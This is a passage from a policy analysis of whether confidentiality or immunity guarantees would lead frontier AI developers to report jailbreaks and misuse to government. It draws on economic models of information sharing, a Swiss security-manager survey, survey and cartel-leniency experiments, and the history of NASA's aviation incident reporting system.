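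Now suppose that the promise of secrecy fails with probability q, and that p then returns to 5 percent. The developer's overall risk is 1 percent plus q times 4 percentage points. It breaks even when this risk is 2 percent, so q is 25 percent. A developer that puts the chance of failure above one in four will not report, even if it thinks the promise will probably hold.

Doubt about renewal can therefore weaken a promise well before it expires. Lapses of the 2015 Act matter most to a company deciding whether to build a sharing program that must run for years. The value of q is probably higher for promises that rest only on agency policy, such as those the White House memo calls for.

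Companies can also learn about p from what happens to other people's reports. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two incidents at the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a reporting center sponsored by the US government. In January 2003, a security firm, Next Generation Software Services, accused CERT of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and cut ties with it. In the other incident, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

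### Free riding

The condition above treats B as fixed, but a company's benefit from sharing may depend on how others respond. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model this response but leave out leaks. In their model, two firms each spend money on security, which lowers their chance of a breach with diminishing returns. Each firm also shares some fraction of what it learns, and the other firm benefits as if it had done part of that spending itself. A firm loses nothing by sharing, and neither firm profits from the other's breach.

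If an outside body can enforce sharing, both firms gain. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million without sharing, and each must share half of what it learns. In the simplest version of the model, each then spends about $6.7 million and receives the equivalent of $3.3 million from its partner, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost. In the general version, a firm's security may rise or fall, but its total costs, including expected losses from breaches, always fall. The firms still spend less than would be best for society, because each ignores the protection its spending gives the other.

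If the firms can choose how much to share, the gains disappear. When the first firm shares more, the second is better protected and cuts its own security spending, which leaves it with less to pass back. The first firm ends up worse off for having shared, and the second faces the same problem. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its own choice, is for both to share nothing.

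In this model, p × C is already zero and the firms still do not share information, so a confidentiality guarantee would not change their decision. This result counts against expecting confidentiality alone to bring disclosure.

The argument is weaker for reports to a government. In the model, a firm loses by sharing only because its partner then has less to give back. If the partner was giving nothing, the firm has nothing to lose, and by the model's equations it is indifferent between sharing and staying silent. A developer that reports to an agency and hears little in return is in roughly that position, so a small reward or a small fear could decide whether it reports. A guarantee could remove the fear, but the developer would still need some reason to report.

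The paper's remedy is to make each firm pay for the harm it does to others by withholding information. The sharing organization would charge each member for its partners' actual losses from breaches, and give it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those partners could expect if all members shared fully and spent the ideal amount on security. If they did, the charge and subsidy would cancel out on average. But the organization would have to know each member's losses and how the member's spending affects its risk, and members might not want to reveal either. Gordon and colleagues also suggest regulation, government-subsidized insurance, and subsidies tied to how much a firm shares.

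### Sharing between competitors

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms sell similar products. They first decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Shared information may leak, and customers who learn of a firm's breaches buy less from it, and some switch to its rival. But sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival's product, because they know the rival is learning from the firm's experience.

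In this model, a firm gains from strengthening demand for its rival's product because the rival then raises its price, which lets the first firm charge more too. Sharing therefore softens price competition, and firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, because price competition would otherwise hurt them more. Larger firms also share more, since they earn the extra margin on more sales. When one firm shares more, the other does too.

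In this model, a confidentiality guarantee increases sharing. With the formula that Gal-Or and Ghose use to illustrate leak costs, halving those costs doubles the amount that firms share at a given level of security spending. But this holds only if sharing makes customers more confident in the rival. If it makes them less confident, firms share nothing, however well the recipient protects the information.

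Frontier AI developers are large and compete closely, so they look like good candidates for sharing under this model. But their business customers may not respond as the model requires. If these customers worry about AI misuse in general, news that developers share information about jailbreaks might reassure them about every developer's products. If they mostly want the supplier with the cleanest record, a developer gains when misuse embarrasses its rivals and has little reason to help prevent it.

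Two features of the model call for caution. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that leak costs are small when firms share little and large when they share everything. This assumption largely guarantees that firms in the model will share part of what they know. Also, some of the firms' gain comes from customers paying higher prices, so antitrust officials might worry about a sharing arrangement even if its members never discuss prices.

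### Compulsory reporting and inspections

A government can also require reports and look for companies that hide things. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model an authority that uses breach reports to help other firms protect themselves. The firm that reports gains nothing from its own report and pays a disclosure cost, D, which includes paperwork and any business it loses if the news gets out. A firm that conceals a breach pays nothing extra unless an inspector finds it, in which case it pays D plus a fine, F. If a is the chance of an inspection, the firm reports when

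a ≥ D / (D + F)

If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the government has to inspect half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so it would have needed some 40,000 inspections in each period. Without inspections, a fine of any size has no effect, because the government never discovers violations.

Confidentiality makes such a law much cheaper to enforce. If secrecy cut the disclosure cost by 90 percent and the fine stayed the same, the required inspection rate would fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent, or roughly 7,300 German firms. Small fines raise the required rate. If an incident report would cost an AI developer $10 million, New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would deter concealment only if the state caught at least ten of every eleven concealed incidents. US environmental regulators have long combined the threat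 of inspection with leniency for companies that report themselves.

Heavier fines also punish firms that never noticed a breach, because an inspector cannot tell them from firms that hid one. Laube and Böhme's calculations assume that firms miss 20 percent of their breaches. Too many inspections also push firms into spending more on security than is worthwhile for society. Laube and Böhme conclude that compulsory reporting makes most sense when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs firms little, firms detect most of their breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. They found no empirical evidence for the last condition.

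Laube and Böhme (2015) find in a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, that compulsory sharing leads firms to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. A law that punished only knowing concealment could instead lead AI developers to spend too little on detection, because a developer that does not examine its customers' activity knows of no misuse to report.

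### Larger groups and other incentives

Economists have developed many variations on these models. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) reviews 12 studies of threat sharing. The earliest involve two firms, later ones add more firms and a trusted third party that pools and anonymizes the data, and the most recent let each firm in a network choose its own sharing partners. *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme, 2017), a broader survey, found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical tests are often missing. A model that assumes sharing is beneficial cannot show whether an agency would do anything useful with a report.

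A larger group may reduce free riding if members have to contribute to stay in it. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) examines competing firms that can pool private information. A firm that withholds its own information loses access to everyone else's, and in a large group this loss can outweigh the advantage of secrecy. As the number of firms grows, all of them share under a wider range of conditions, even without privacy protection. There are few frontier AI developers, so their pool is small, and sharing under the 2015 Act does not entitle a firm to anything in return.

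*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a different way to raise B. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined a reporting scheme, and get it back in installments as long as they took part in good faith. They would report to government rather than to competitors. In the invented example above, with p at 5 percent, the developer's benefit is $0.3 million less than its expected loss, so an installment larger than that would lead it to report without any new promise of secrecy. Good faith would be hard to judge, because a developer that files no reports may have nothing to report.

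AI may also change how much secrecy matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as AI makes software flaws easy to find, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them, so defenders will have a head start only while they have a newer model than attackers. If this is right, leaking a vulnerability report does less added harm than before, and delivering it late does more. Secrecy would still matter to a company that mainly fears lawsuits.

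### Warnings that encourage a rival

In the models so far, a company fears how others will use the contents of its report. An AI developer may also fear what a rival will infer from the fact that it reported at all. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects produce such findings more often. A rival then decides whether to bring forward its next research investment, weighing the confirmed danger against the chance that it is falling behind.

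An advanced laboratory withholds more of its findings because it has more to lose if a rival speeds up to catch it. The rival knows this, so it infers less progress from a warning than it would from a randomly chosen finding. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that chasing those that still gave warnings would no longer be worthwhile. Under a wide range of conditions, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

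An invented example shows the effect of increasing the reward for warning. Sixty percent of the laboratories with evidence of a hazard are advanced. If a rival speeds up to chase the laboratory that sent the warning, that laboratory loses $2 million if it is advanced and $1 million if it is less advanced. The cost of preparing a warning is uniformly distributed between zero and $5 million. The rival gains from speeding up only if the sender has at least a 40 percent chance of being advanced.

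| | Benefit from warning: $1.4 million | Benefit from warning: $2.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8% | 12% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 18% | 27% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard findings that lead to a speed-up | 6% | 13.5% |

Raising the benefit by 50 percent produces 50 percent more warnings but more than doubles the number of times the rival speeds up. In both columns, 40 percent of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, so someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them but miss how much the race had intensified.

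A confidential channel can help with this problem. Ding finds that when laboratories can also report in confidence to a narrower audience, advanced ones divide their reports between the two channels, and the rival speeds up after far fewer of the public warnings. Counting reports would not capture this benefit. But the channel has to conceal the existence of a report, not just its technical details. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it withheld details of the unpatched ones, but every competitor learned that such a model existed.

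It is hard to tell how often warnings cause rivals to speed up. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access program shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but public records do not show that one caused the other. In a clearer example from mathematics, OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

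Ding's model also gives a reason for caution about rewards. If a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even after allowing for the rival's reaction. The laboratory would suffer in the accident too, so it warns only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster race. A subsidy may lead it to warn even when the protection does not outweigh that danger. In the model, a subsidy reduces accident risk only if the laboratory's own stake in avoiding the accident is small enough, and even then only up to a limit. The same concern could apply to a deposit that developers earn back by reporting, if rivals learn about the reports.

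### Reading silence as bad news

According to an older argument in economics, companies may disclose without any confidentiality guarantee. Suppose every developer has tested its safeguards and received a score from 0 to 100, which it can prove at no cost. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume an average score of 50, so developers above 50 publish theirs. Outsiders then conclude that the silent ones average about 25, and those above 25 publish. Outsiders' estimate keeps falling and more developers publish, until only the worst has any reason to hide its score. Economists call this process unraveling.

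Unraveling stops early if outsiders do not know whether a developer has anything to disclose. Suppose only half the developers have run the test, outsiders do not know which half, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A silent developer may be untested, with safeguards of average quality. Developers that scored below about 41 can therefore hide among the untested ones, and outsiders are right to rate a silent developer's safeguards at about 41. If 90 percent have run the test, silence is more likely to mean a withheld low score, and the cutoff drops to about 24.

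Most threat information resembles the second case. A government usually does not know whether a developer has found a jailbreak or caught a customer designing a weapon, so it learns little when the developer reports nothing. Ding's model includes this uncertainty, because a laboratory that has found no hazard has nothing to publish, and its rival cannot tell it from one that is hiding something. Laube and Böhme's inspectors have a similar problem even after they find a breach.

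A confidentiality guarantee should matter least for scheduled tests and most for chance discoveries. An agency that knows a developer tested a model for biological capabilities before release can ask for the result and treat a refusal as a warning. But if a developer discovers a rocket program by chance, an agency that has never heard of the program cannot ask about it.

Ding also finds a possible outcome in which no laboratory warns, because each expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of great progress. This can happen if the benefit from warning is no greater than even a less advanced laboratory's loss from a chase. Ding argues that this outcome is fragile because less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from warning first. A rival that understood this would see no reason to chase the first laboratory to warn.

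A confidentiality guarantee may itself weaken unraveling. Once companies can report in confidence, a company that says nothing in public may already have told the government, so customers and journalists have less reason to treat its silence as a bad sign. The guarantee could therefore increase what officials learn but reduce what companies disclose to the public.

### What data could refute

The models make predictions that evidence could contradict.

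| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The sharing condition | A credible guarantee increases sharing, but only among companies that gain something from it | Sharing does not change, or rises just as much where companies gain nothing |
| Gordon and colleagues | Members of a sharing group contribute little without an extra reward | Members contribute steadily without one |
| Gal-Or and Ghose | Larger firms and closer competitors share more | They share less than others |
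| Laube and Böhme | Fines bring reports only when inspections are likely enough | Fines work without inspections |
| Ding | Advanced laboratories withhold more of their warnings | They warn as readily as others |
| Unraveling | Companies disclose results that outsiders know exist | Companies often withhold such results at no cost to themselves |

The largest AI developers are generally also the most advanced, so Gal-Or and Ghose's model suggests that they will share more than smaller ones, while Ding's suggests that they will withhold more of their most alarming findings. Both predictions could be right, but about different kinds of information. A developer might freely share malware signatures, which reveal little about its progress, and still keep quiet about what its next model can do.

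Testing Ding's prediction would require knowing how many hazards each laboratory found, including those it never reported. The sharing condition is easier to test, because researchers can compare the same companies before and after a legal protection begins or ends. But a short lapse in protection is a weak test, because companies that expect Congress to restore the law within weeks can postpone a sensitive report or carry on with routine ones. The total number of reports may then barely change, even if the protection matters a great deal.

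## What firms say, and what experiments show

Asking the people who decide is the most direct way to learn why companies withhold threat information. The most careful survey found that security managers share more when they expect help in return and less when sharing takes effort. The survey did not cover legal risk, and the groups that do raise it are often lobbying for protection from it. Experiments avoid this conflict of interest, but nearly all of them study households or students instead of companies.

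### The Swiss survey

For *To share or not to share* (2019), Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues surveyed the closed user group of MELANI-net, the Swiss national ISAC run jointly by government and private industry, in autumn 2017. The group's 424 members were senior security managers in banking, energy, health, government and other sectors. Membership was voluntary, and no Swiss law required anyone to share information. The survey drew 262 responses, of which 188 were complete enough for the main analysis.

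The survey measured sharing by asking members how often they shared their own experience, knowledge and documents with the center, and how often they commented on warnings others posted. In this group, a comment was the usual first step toward a face-to-face meeting, where members exchanged the details.

Members tended to agree that sharing reduces security risks, averaging 4.1 out of 5 on questions about it, but averaged only 2.7 out of 5 on how often they shared their own knowledge. The typical member commented on between a tenth and a third of the warnings they could have commented on.

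| Factor | Sharing one's own knowledge | Responding to others' warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting help and answers in return | More | More |
| Finding that sharing takes time and effort | Less | Less |
| Expecting higher pay, a bonus or job security | More | No clear link |
| Trusting that colleagues' information is useful | More | No clear link |
| Believing that sharing reduces risk | No clear link | More |
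| Hoping for a better reputation | No clear link | No clear link |

None of these factors dominates. By the survey's estimates, two members who differ by one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap, on any one of the four factors linked to sharing one's own knowledge differ in their sharing by only 0.13 to 0.18 points on the five-point scale. For responding to warnings, time and effort matter most, followed by the expectation of help in return.

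Material rewards and useful information partly substitute for each other. Among members with average trust in their colleagues' information, those who expected pay or job security in return shared more. Among members whose trust was one standard deviation above average, the estimated link between expected rewards and sharing nearly disappeared. An agency that sends back good analysis may therefore have less need to pay for reports.

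This survey measured trust by whether members found colleagues' information reliable and useful, not by whether they thought colleagues could keep a secret. The question closest to the subject of confidentiality guarantees was whether colleagues would take advantage of what a member shared, but Mermoud et al. dropped it because the answers did not fit statistically with the rest of the scale.

The survey could not measure the effect of confidentiality, because every member had much the same protection. The government vetted members before admitting them, the group published nothing, and members chose whom to share with. Members still shared fairly little, so strong confidentiality was evidently not enough to produce frequent sharing, although they might have shared even less without it.

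These are also correlations between survey answers, so they don't prove cause and effect. Time and effort may discourage sharing, but people who share often may get quicker at it and find it easier.

### Where legal fear ranks

*Incentives and Challenges for Information Sharing* (2010), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, comes closer to ranking legal risk against other barriers. ENISA interviewed people who worked in information exchanges, then ran a two-round Delphi exercise, in which experts rate a list of factors, see how the group answered, and rate them again. The experts ranked saving money and receiving good-quality, practical information as the top incentives. They ranked poor-quality information, risks to reputation and poor management of the exchange as the top barriers.

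Legal barriers were not in that top group. ENISA stressed in announcing the report that economic incentives mattered much more to practitioners than the academic literature suggested. But it consulted only a few experts from a handful of countries and did not claim that their views held for all exchanges.

The ranking supports secrecy more than immunity, because immunity does not protect a company's reputation. Neither promise would improve the quality of the information that members get back, which the experts put at the top of both lists.

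American panels have given legal questions more weight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, convened representatives of seven critical infrastructure sectors on September 17, 2025 for *Cybersecurity Regulations*. They recommended renewing or revising the 2015 Act in the near term. GAO reported that they also saw a longer-term opportunity in making shared cybersecurity information confidential. However, the panel was about reconciling overlapping federal regulations, so legal questions were bound to come up. The Act was also due to expire less than two weeks later.

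GAO held a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and academia for its report *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November. Several of them named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges for defenders who use AI. The report lists better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options. The experts' complaint confirms that people want more sharing, but it does not establish that confidentiality would produce it.

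In these sources, the most important factor is whether firms get something useful in return for sharing, followed closely by staff time. Lack of trust also matters, at least when it means doubt about the quality of the information. Legal fear ranks lower among people who already take part in exchanges and higher among those who represent an industry in Washington. No published interview study of AI company staff appears to rank these barriers, so it is unclear whether the same order holds for reports of jailbreaks or failed biological safeguards. Legal fear could well rank higher for these reports, since they describe a weakness in the company's own product.

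### Why stated reasons can mislead

Firms that would benefit from legal protection have a reason to say that they can't share without it. The 35 industry groups whose campaign DiMolfetta covered in November 2026 warned that sharing could suffer without the protection. They may be right, but the protection shields their members from lawsuits whether or not it affects sharing, so they would have reason to give the same warning either way.

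Lawyers add to the impression that legal risk is decisive. Mary Alexander Myers, who leads the cybersecurity practice at the law firm Jones Day, told Global Finance that a company should assume regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain whatever it shares. This is sensible advice, and a company that hears it will mention legal risk when asked why it shares so little, whether or not the advice changed what it did.

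A firm can truthfully name legal risk as its main obstacle to reporting and still not report once it has a confidentiality guarantee. In the invented example from the previous section, both developers could have given that answer before the guarantee, but the guarantee persuades only one to report a jailbreak. The other has almost nothing to gain and stays silent. A survey question about only the main obstacle could not distinguish the two developers.

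The choice of respondents can also bias the ranking in the other direction. The Swiss managers and most of ENISA's experts belonged to organizations that had already joined an exchange. A company whose lawyers refused to let it join would not appear in such a survey, so the results probably understate legal fears. Security managers also experience directly how much time sharing takes, whereas a legal department may forbid whole categories of sharing before any manager considers a particular report.

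Surveys could reduce these problems by asking about specific decisions. A researcher could ask a security manager about the last threat the company did not report, who decided not to report it, and what the company would have gained by reporting it. A guarantee might well have changed the outcome if lawyers stopped the report of a flaw that the agency could have helped fix, but it would have made no difference if nobody had time to write the report.

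### Random promises to survey respondents

Survey researchers, like the government, want sensitive information from sources that are free to refuse. For decades they have tested promises of confidentiality by randomly assigning which promise each person receives. If people who receive a stronger promise respond more often, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the promise is the likely cause.

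Singer, von Thurn and Miller (1995) combined these experiments in a meta-analysis, *Confidentiality assurances and response*. They found no support for the general claim that stronger assurances improve response. They did find that assurances had a small but statistically significant benefit when the questions were sensitive, and this benefit persisted when they controlled for other differences between the experiments.

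Misuse reports and jailbreaks are sensitive for a developer, so the positive result is more relevant to them. Malicious addresses are more like ordinary survey questions, where a promise of confidentiality made no general difference. By analogy, a guarantee would probably do little to encourage firms to share routine threat indicators, and somewhat more to encourage them to report their own failures. Those reports are also scarcer, so even a small increase could be valuable.

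Singer had earlier examined individual answers in an experiment with sensitive interviews. People who agreed to take part skipped very few questions. The only questions that more than 3 percent declined to answer were about what people had done, not their attitudes. Respondents assured of absolute confidentiality skipped those questions less often than the other two groups did, and some of the differences were statistically significant. But the assurance had no large or consistent effect on the overall quality of the answers.

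In the same experiment, asking people to sign a consent form before the interview seemed to put them on guard, and Singer suggested asking for the signature afterward. The written statement that the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program requires might have a similar effect, leading a security engineer in a hurry to call the legal department before submitting anything.

A much larger experiment tested the wording of the promise. Dillman, Singer and Clark describe how researchers sent census forms to a national sample of 30,000 households, with one of two prominent confidentiality assurances. The researchers also varied the reason given for replying, telling some households about the benefits of the census and others that the law required them to answer.

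Neither the choice of assurance nor the appeal to benefits significantly affected how many households returned the form. The statement that the law required a response raised the completion rate, even when it appeared only on the envelope.

This experiment compared two assurances, so its result is better evidence about strengthening a promise than about making one. The 2015 Act already protects American companies when they share threat indicators, so Congress might strengthen the wording of that protection and see little change in sharing. The envelope result supports compulsory reporting, although a short census form is easy to fill in and rarely harms the person who does so.

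### When a promise arouses suspicion

Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992), in *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys*, found that people who read a more elaborate assurance of confidentiality expected more sensitive questions and were less willing to take part. An elaborate assurance may alert people to a danger they had not considered.

Large AI developers are unlikely to react this way, because their lawyers have already considered the dangers. A small software company that has never reported anything to the government is more likely to. If its first contact with an agency is several pages about lawsuits, regulators and criminal penalties, its managers may reasonably decide not to share anything. Such a company might respond better to a short promise, with the full terms available on request.

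Some people do not believe promises of confidentiality. Federal law protects census answers, and the Census Bureau has a good record of keeping them confidential, but not everyone trusts it to do so. In *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, Mayer (2002) reviewed focus groups and other small studies going back to the late 1970s. About 20 of the sources had found people who did not believe or understand that the bureau keeps answers confidential, and about half as many had found people who feared that agencies would share their data with one another. These studies are too small to show how common such views are.

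Companies have firmer grounds for the second fear. The bureau is not allowed to pass an individual's answers to prosecutors, whereas threat indicators go to the Justice Department automatically. A developer can judge from the statute how well the use limits protect it, but it must also judge whether officials will respect them. A long record of kept promises might ease that doubt more than better wording, which would do little.

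Mayer also describes interviews in which people decided case by case whether to give the government private information. They wanted to know that the body asking was legitimate and that each question was relevant to its work, and they weighed the benefits against the risks. The researcher who interviewed them recommended explaining the purpose of each question separately. An agency that wants to know how a jailbreak works could explain which defenders need the details, instead of putting one general notice on the whole form.

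Households differ from companies in ways that limit all of these comparisons. A person who answers a survey typically risks embarrassment, while a developer may risk millions of dollars or an order to take a model offline. These higher stakes could make a credible guarantee matter more to a developer than to a household, but a developer also has lawyers to find the exceptions in an agency's guarantee, which could make it matter less.

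### Immunity for firms that confess

Economists have run laboratory experiments on a different kind of promise, leniency, under which the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess pays a reduced fine or none. Participants play the part of firms in a market, where they can illegally discuss prices and each can report the group.

*Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants acted as firms in groups of three, selling identical products and competing only once. Some groups faced ordinary fines if a member reported the cartel, while in others a member could escape the fine by reporting it. Prices were lower under this leniency rule than under ordinary fines.

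Bigoni and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, had participants act as firms and compete repeatedly in pairs, which is more realistic because real cartels last for years. Ordinary fines discouraged participants from forming cartels but raised prices in the cartels that did form. Some participants reported their own cartel, and paid the fine themselves, to punish a partner who had undercut the agreed price. The threat of being reported helped hold the remaining cartels together.

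Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone did, although the cartels that survived were more stable. When the experimenters added a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. This fits the sharing condition, which implies that protection works best for companies that also have something to gain.

But much of leniency's effect comes from the fear that a partner will confess first. In a later experiment by the same researchers, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), high fines combined with leniency had a strong effect even when the authority had no chance of discovering a cartel by itself, because the participants were worried about each other.

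The fear that a partner will confess can greatly increase a firm's expected loss from staying silent. In an invented example, the fine is $10 million and the authority has a 10 percent chance of discovering the cartel unaided. A firm that trusts its partner completely expects to lose $1 million by staying silent. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the partner will confess, its expected loss rises to $3.7 million, which makes confessing first look much more attractive.

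An AI developer that discovers a jailbreak internally has no such partner, so its expected loss stays at the equivalent of $1 million. Immunity should therefore bring fewer reports from developers than from cartels. A developer's position is closer to a cartel member's when an employee may be willing to go to the authorities, or when the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models and each developer has to wonder whether another will report it first. In the second situation, giving immunity only to the first developer that reports might speed up disclosure. It would also discourage the others from adding what they know, and defenders benefit from knowing how the jailbreak behaves on each model.

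These experiments test the effect of immunity, which lets a firm that reports its cartel avoid the fine. A confession exposes the cartel to the authority and the other members, and none of the treatments varied who could learn about the report. The results are therefore not direct evidence about exemptions from freedom of information law or Traffic Light Protocol labels. They are more relevant to the liability relief that the White House memo of December 2026 calls for.

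The experiments also measure success differently. A leniency policy works best when firms are so afraid of confessions that they never form a cartel, and so have nothing to report. A government that wants threat information needs firms to report.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned companies different promises of confidentiality and then measured how much threat information they shared. Mermoud and colleagues called for controlled experiments on security information sharing in 2019, because their own survey could not establish causation. The experimental evidence still comes from households for confidentiality and from simulated cartels for immunity.

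A field experiment would be feasible in a large sharing program. An agency could offer half the members a new written limit on how it will use their reports, leave the others on the existing terms, and compare the two groups after a year. It would have to judge the quality of the reports as well as count them, since members under the new terms might just send more material of little use.

The program would need many members. Suppose 20 percent of companies normally file a sensitive report in a given year, and the agency wants to detect an increase to 30 percent. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 290 companies in each group, or 580 in all. Even all 424 members of the Swiss ISAC would have been too few.

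The experiment has almost no chance of working with frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. Suppose an agency offered the new promise to three randomly chosen developers out of six, and only those three filed reports. That would be the strongest possible result in the promise's favor, but if the promise had no effect and three of the six were going to report anyway, random selection would still produce it one time in 20. Any less clear result would be weak evidence.

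Researchers could instead give security staff and company lawyers a description of an invented incident and ask whether they would report it. Each person would see one version, with the legal protections varied at random. When a survey asks directly about legal protection, respondents can deliberately exaggerate its effect. That would be hard in this experiment because they would not see the other versions. A few hundred participants from many companies might be enough to detect a moderate effect. Their answers would still be hypothetical, and in the Swiss survey, people who thought highly of sharing did not share very much.

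## Confidential reporting in aviation, railways and hospitals

Aviation regulators have changed their promises to pilots and air traffic controllers several times over fifty years, though never as a controlled experiment. Reports rose about tenfold when a research agency replaced the regulator as the recipient, and they did not fall when the regulator later narrowed immunity from penalties. Other things changed at the same time, so the promises may not explain these results. Aviation reports also come from individuals, whereas most information about AI threats belongs to companies.

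### The regulator's own program

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots outside the company.

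The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and punishes violations, set up a reporting program the following spring. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would waive discipline for everyone involved. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or willful misconduct. The promise of secrecy was weaker, since reports went to FAA headquarters and reporters had to request anonymity on the form, which offered it only "to the extent permitted by law".

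The FAA offered generous immunity but received the reports itself, and few people submitted any. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces distrust of the FAA to its earlier study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. The FAA had also run a near-miss reporting system from 1968 to 1971 that offered immunity. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the system, which gave pilots in 1975 good reason to doubt that a new promise of immunity would last.

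### The move to NASA

The FAA then asked NASA, which does aeronautics research and cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. The waiver changed little, keeping the five-day deadline and the protection for everyone involved. According to testimony at a 1979 congressional hearing, the number of reports rose about tenfold.

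*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, or nearly 500 a month. If this was a tenfold increase, the FAA had been getting about 50 a month. About 99 percent of reporters gave NASA enough detail to contact them. Billings and colleagues, who ran the system, concluded that reporters were not worried about exposure. That is fairly persuasive, although reporters also had to give an address to get back the receipt proving they had filed.

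Since immunity hardly changed, the move to NASA is the best evidence that people care who receives their reports. But NASA also gave everyone anonymity automatically. Pilots' and controllers' organizations, most of which had opposed the FAA's program, agreed to recommend the new one after the FAA removed airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. The tenfold figure also came from supporters defending the system against a proposed change.

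### What happens to a report

The ASRS form has a tear-off strip for the reporter's name and telephone number. A NASA reviewer first checks each report for crimes and accidents, which the system's protections do not cover. NASA forwards those reports, with names attached, to the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board. NASA received 12 accident reports in the first three months.

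An analyst with aviation experience reads the rest and may telephone the reporter. In 1979 about 16 percent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached roughly 70 percent of those reporters. NASA then mails the strip back, keeps no copy, and deletes names, companies and other identifying details. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979), this usually took 24 to 48 hours if NASA had no questions. Analysts have to ask their questions first because they can't identify the reporter afterward.

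Reynard, who directed NASA's reporting system, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that analysts are not allowed to check a report with other people. NASA instead sends alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can investigate them. Of the 130 alerts it sent in the first three months, 108 received a reply, and in 70 cases somebody had fixed the problem, was fixing it or planned to. In 19 of those 70 cases, the work had begun before the alert arrived.

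One alert began with a report from a pilot who was approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller had cleared the pilot to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave a heading through an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA already had a similar report from another pilot. Either report alone might have looked like an isolated mistake, but the FAA changed its procedures there after NASA pointed out the pattern.

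Along with the strip, NASA sends reporters a letter of thanks, blank forms and its safety newsletter. Reynard believed that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. NASA has not tested this by withholding feedback from some reporters, but his belief is consistent with the Swiss survey, in which managers shared more when they expected help in return.

### The 1979 fight over immunity

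ASRS combines a use limit with a waiver of penalties. The use limit stops the FAA from using an ASRS report to punish anyone. The waiver also protects a pilot when the FAA learns of the violation in another way, for instance from an inspector who saw it. In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver but keep the use limit and anonymity.

Bond told Congress that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified.

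NASA's data suggested that the waiver blocked enforcement less often than Bond implied. In a sample of about 3,300 FAA inquiries from 1978, only 175 matched a report on file, and the waiver did not apply in 21 of those. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, attributed about 28 percent of the halted cases to the FAA's failure to query NASA within 45 days. Even so, some pilots had clearly escaped punishment by filing reports.

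The pilots' response showed how easily people misunderstand a confidentiality guarantee. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association warned that nobody would describe an incident in detail only to "have the FAA build a case" on it, but under Bond's proposal the FAA would still never have seen the report. Eisenbraun concluded that the FAA's poor credibility had affected how people understood the plan.

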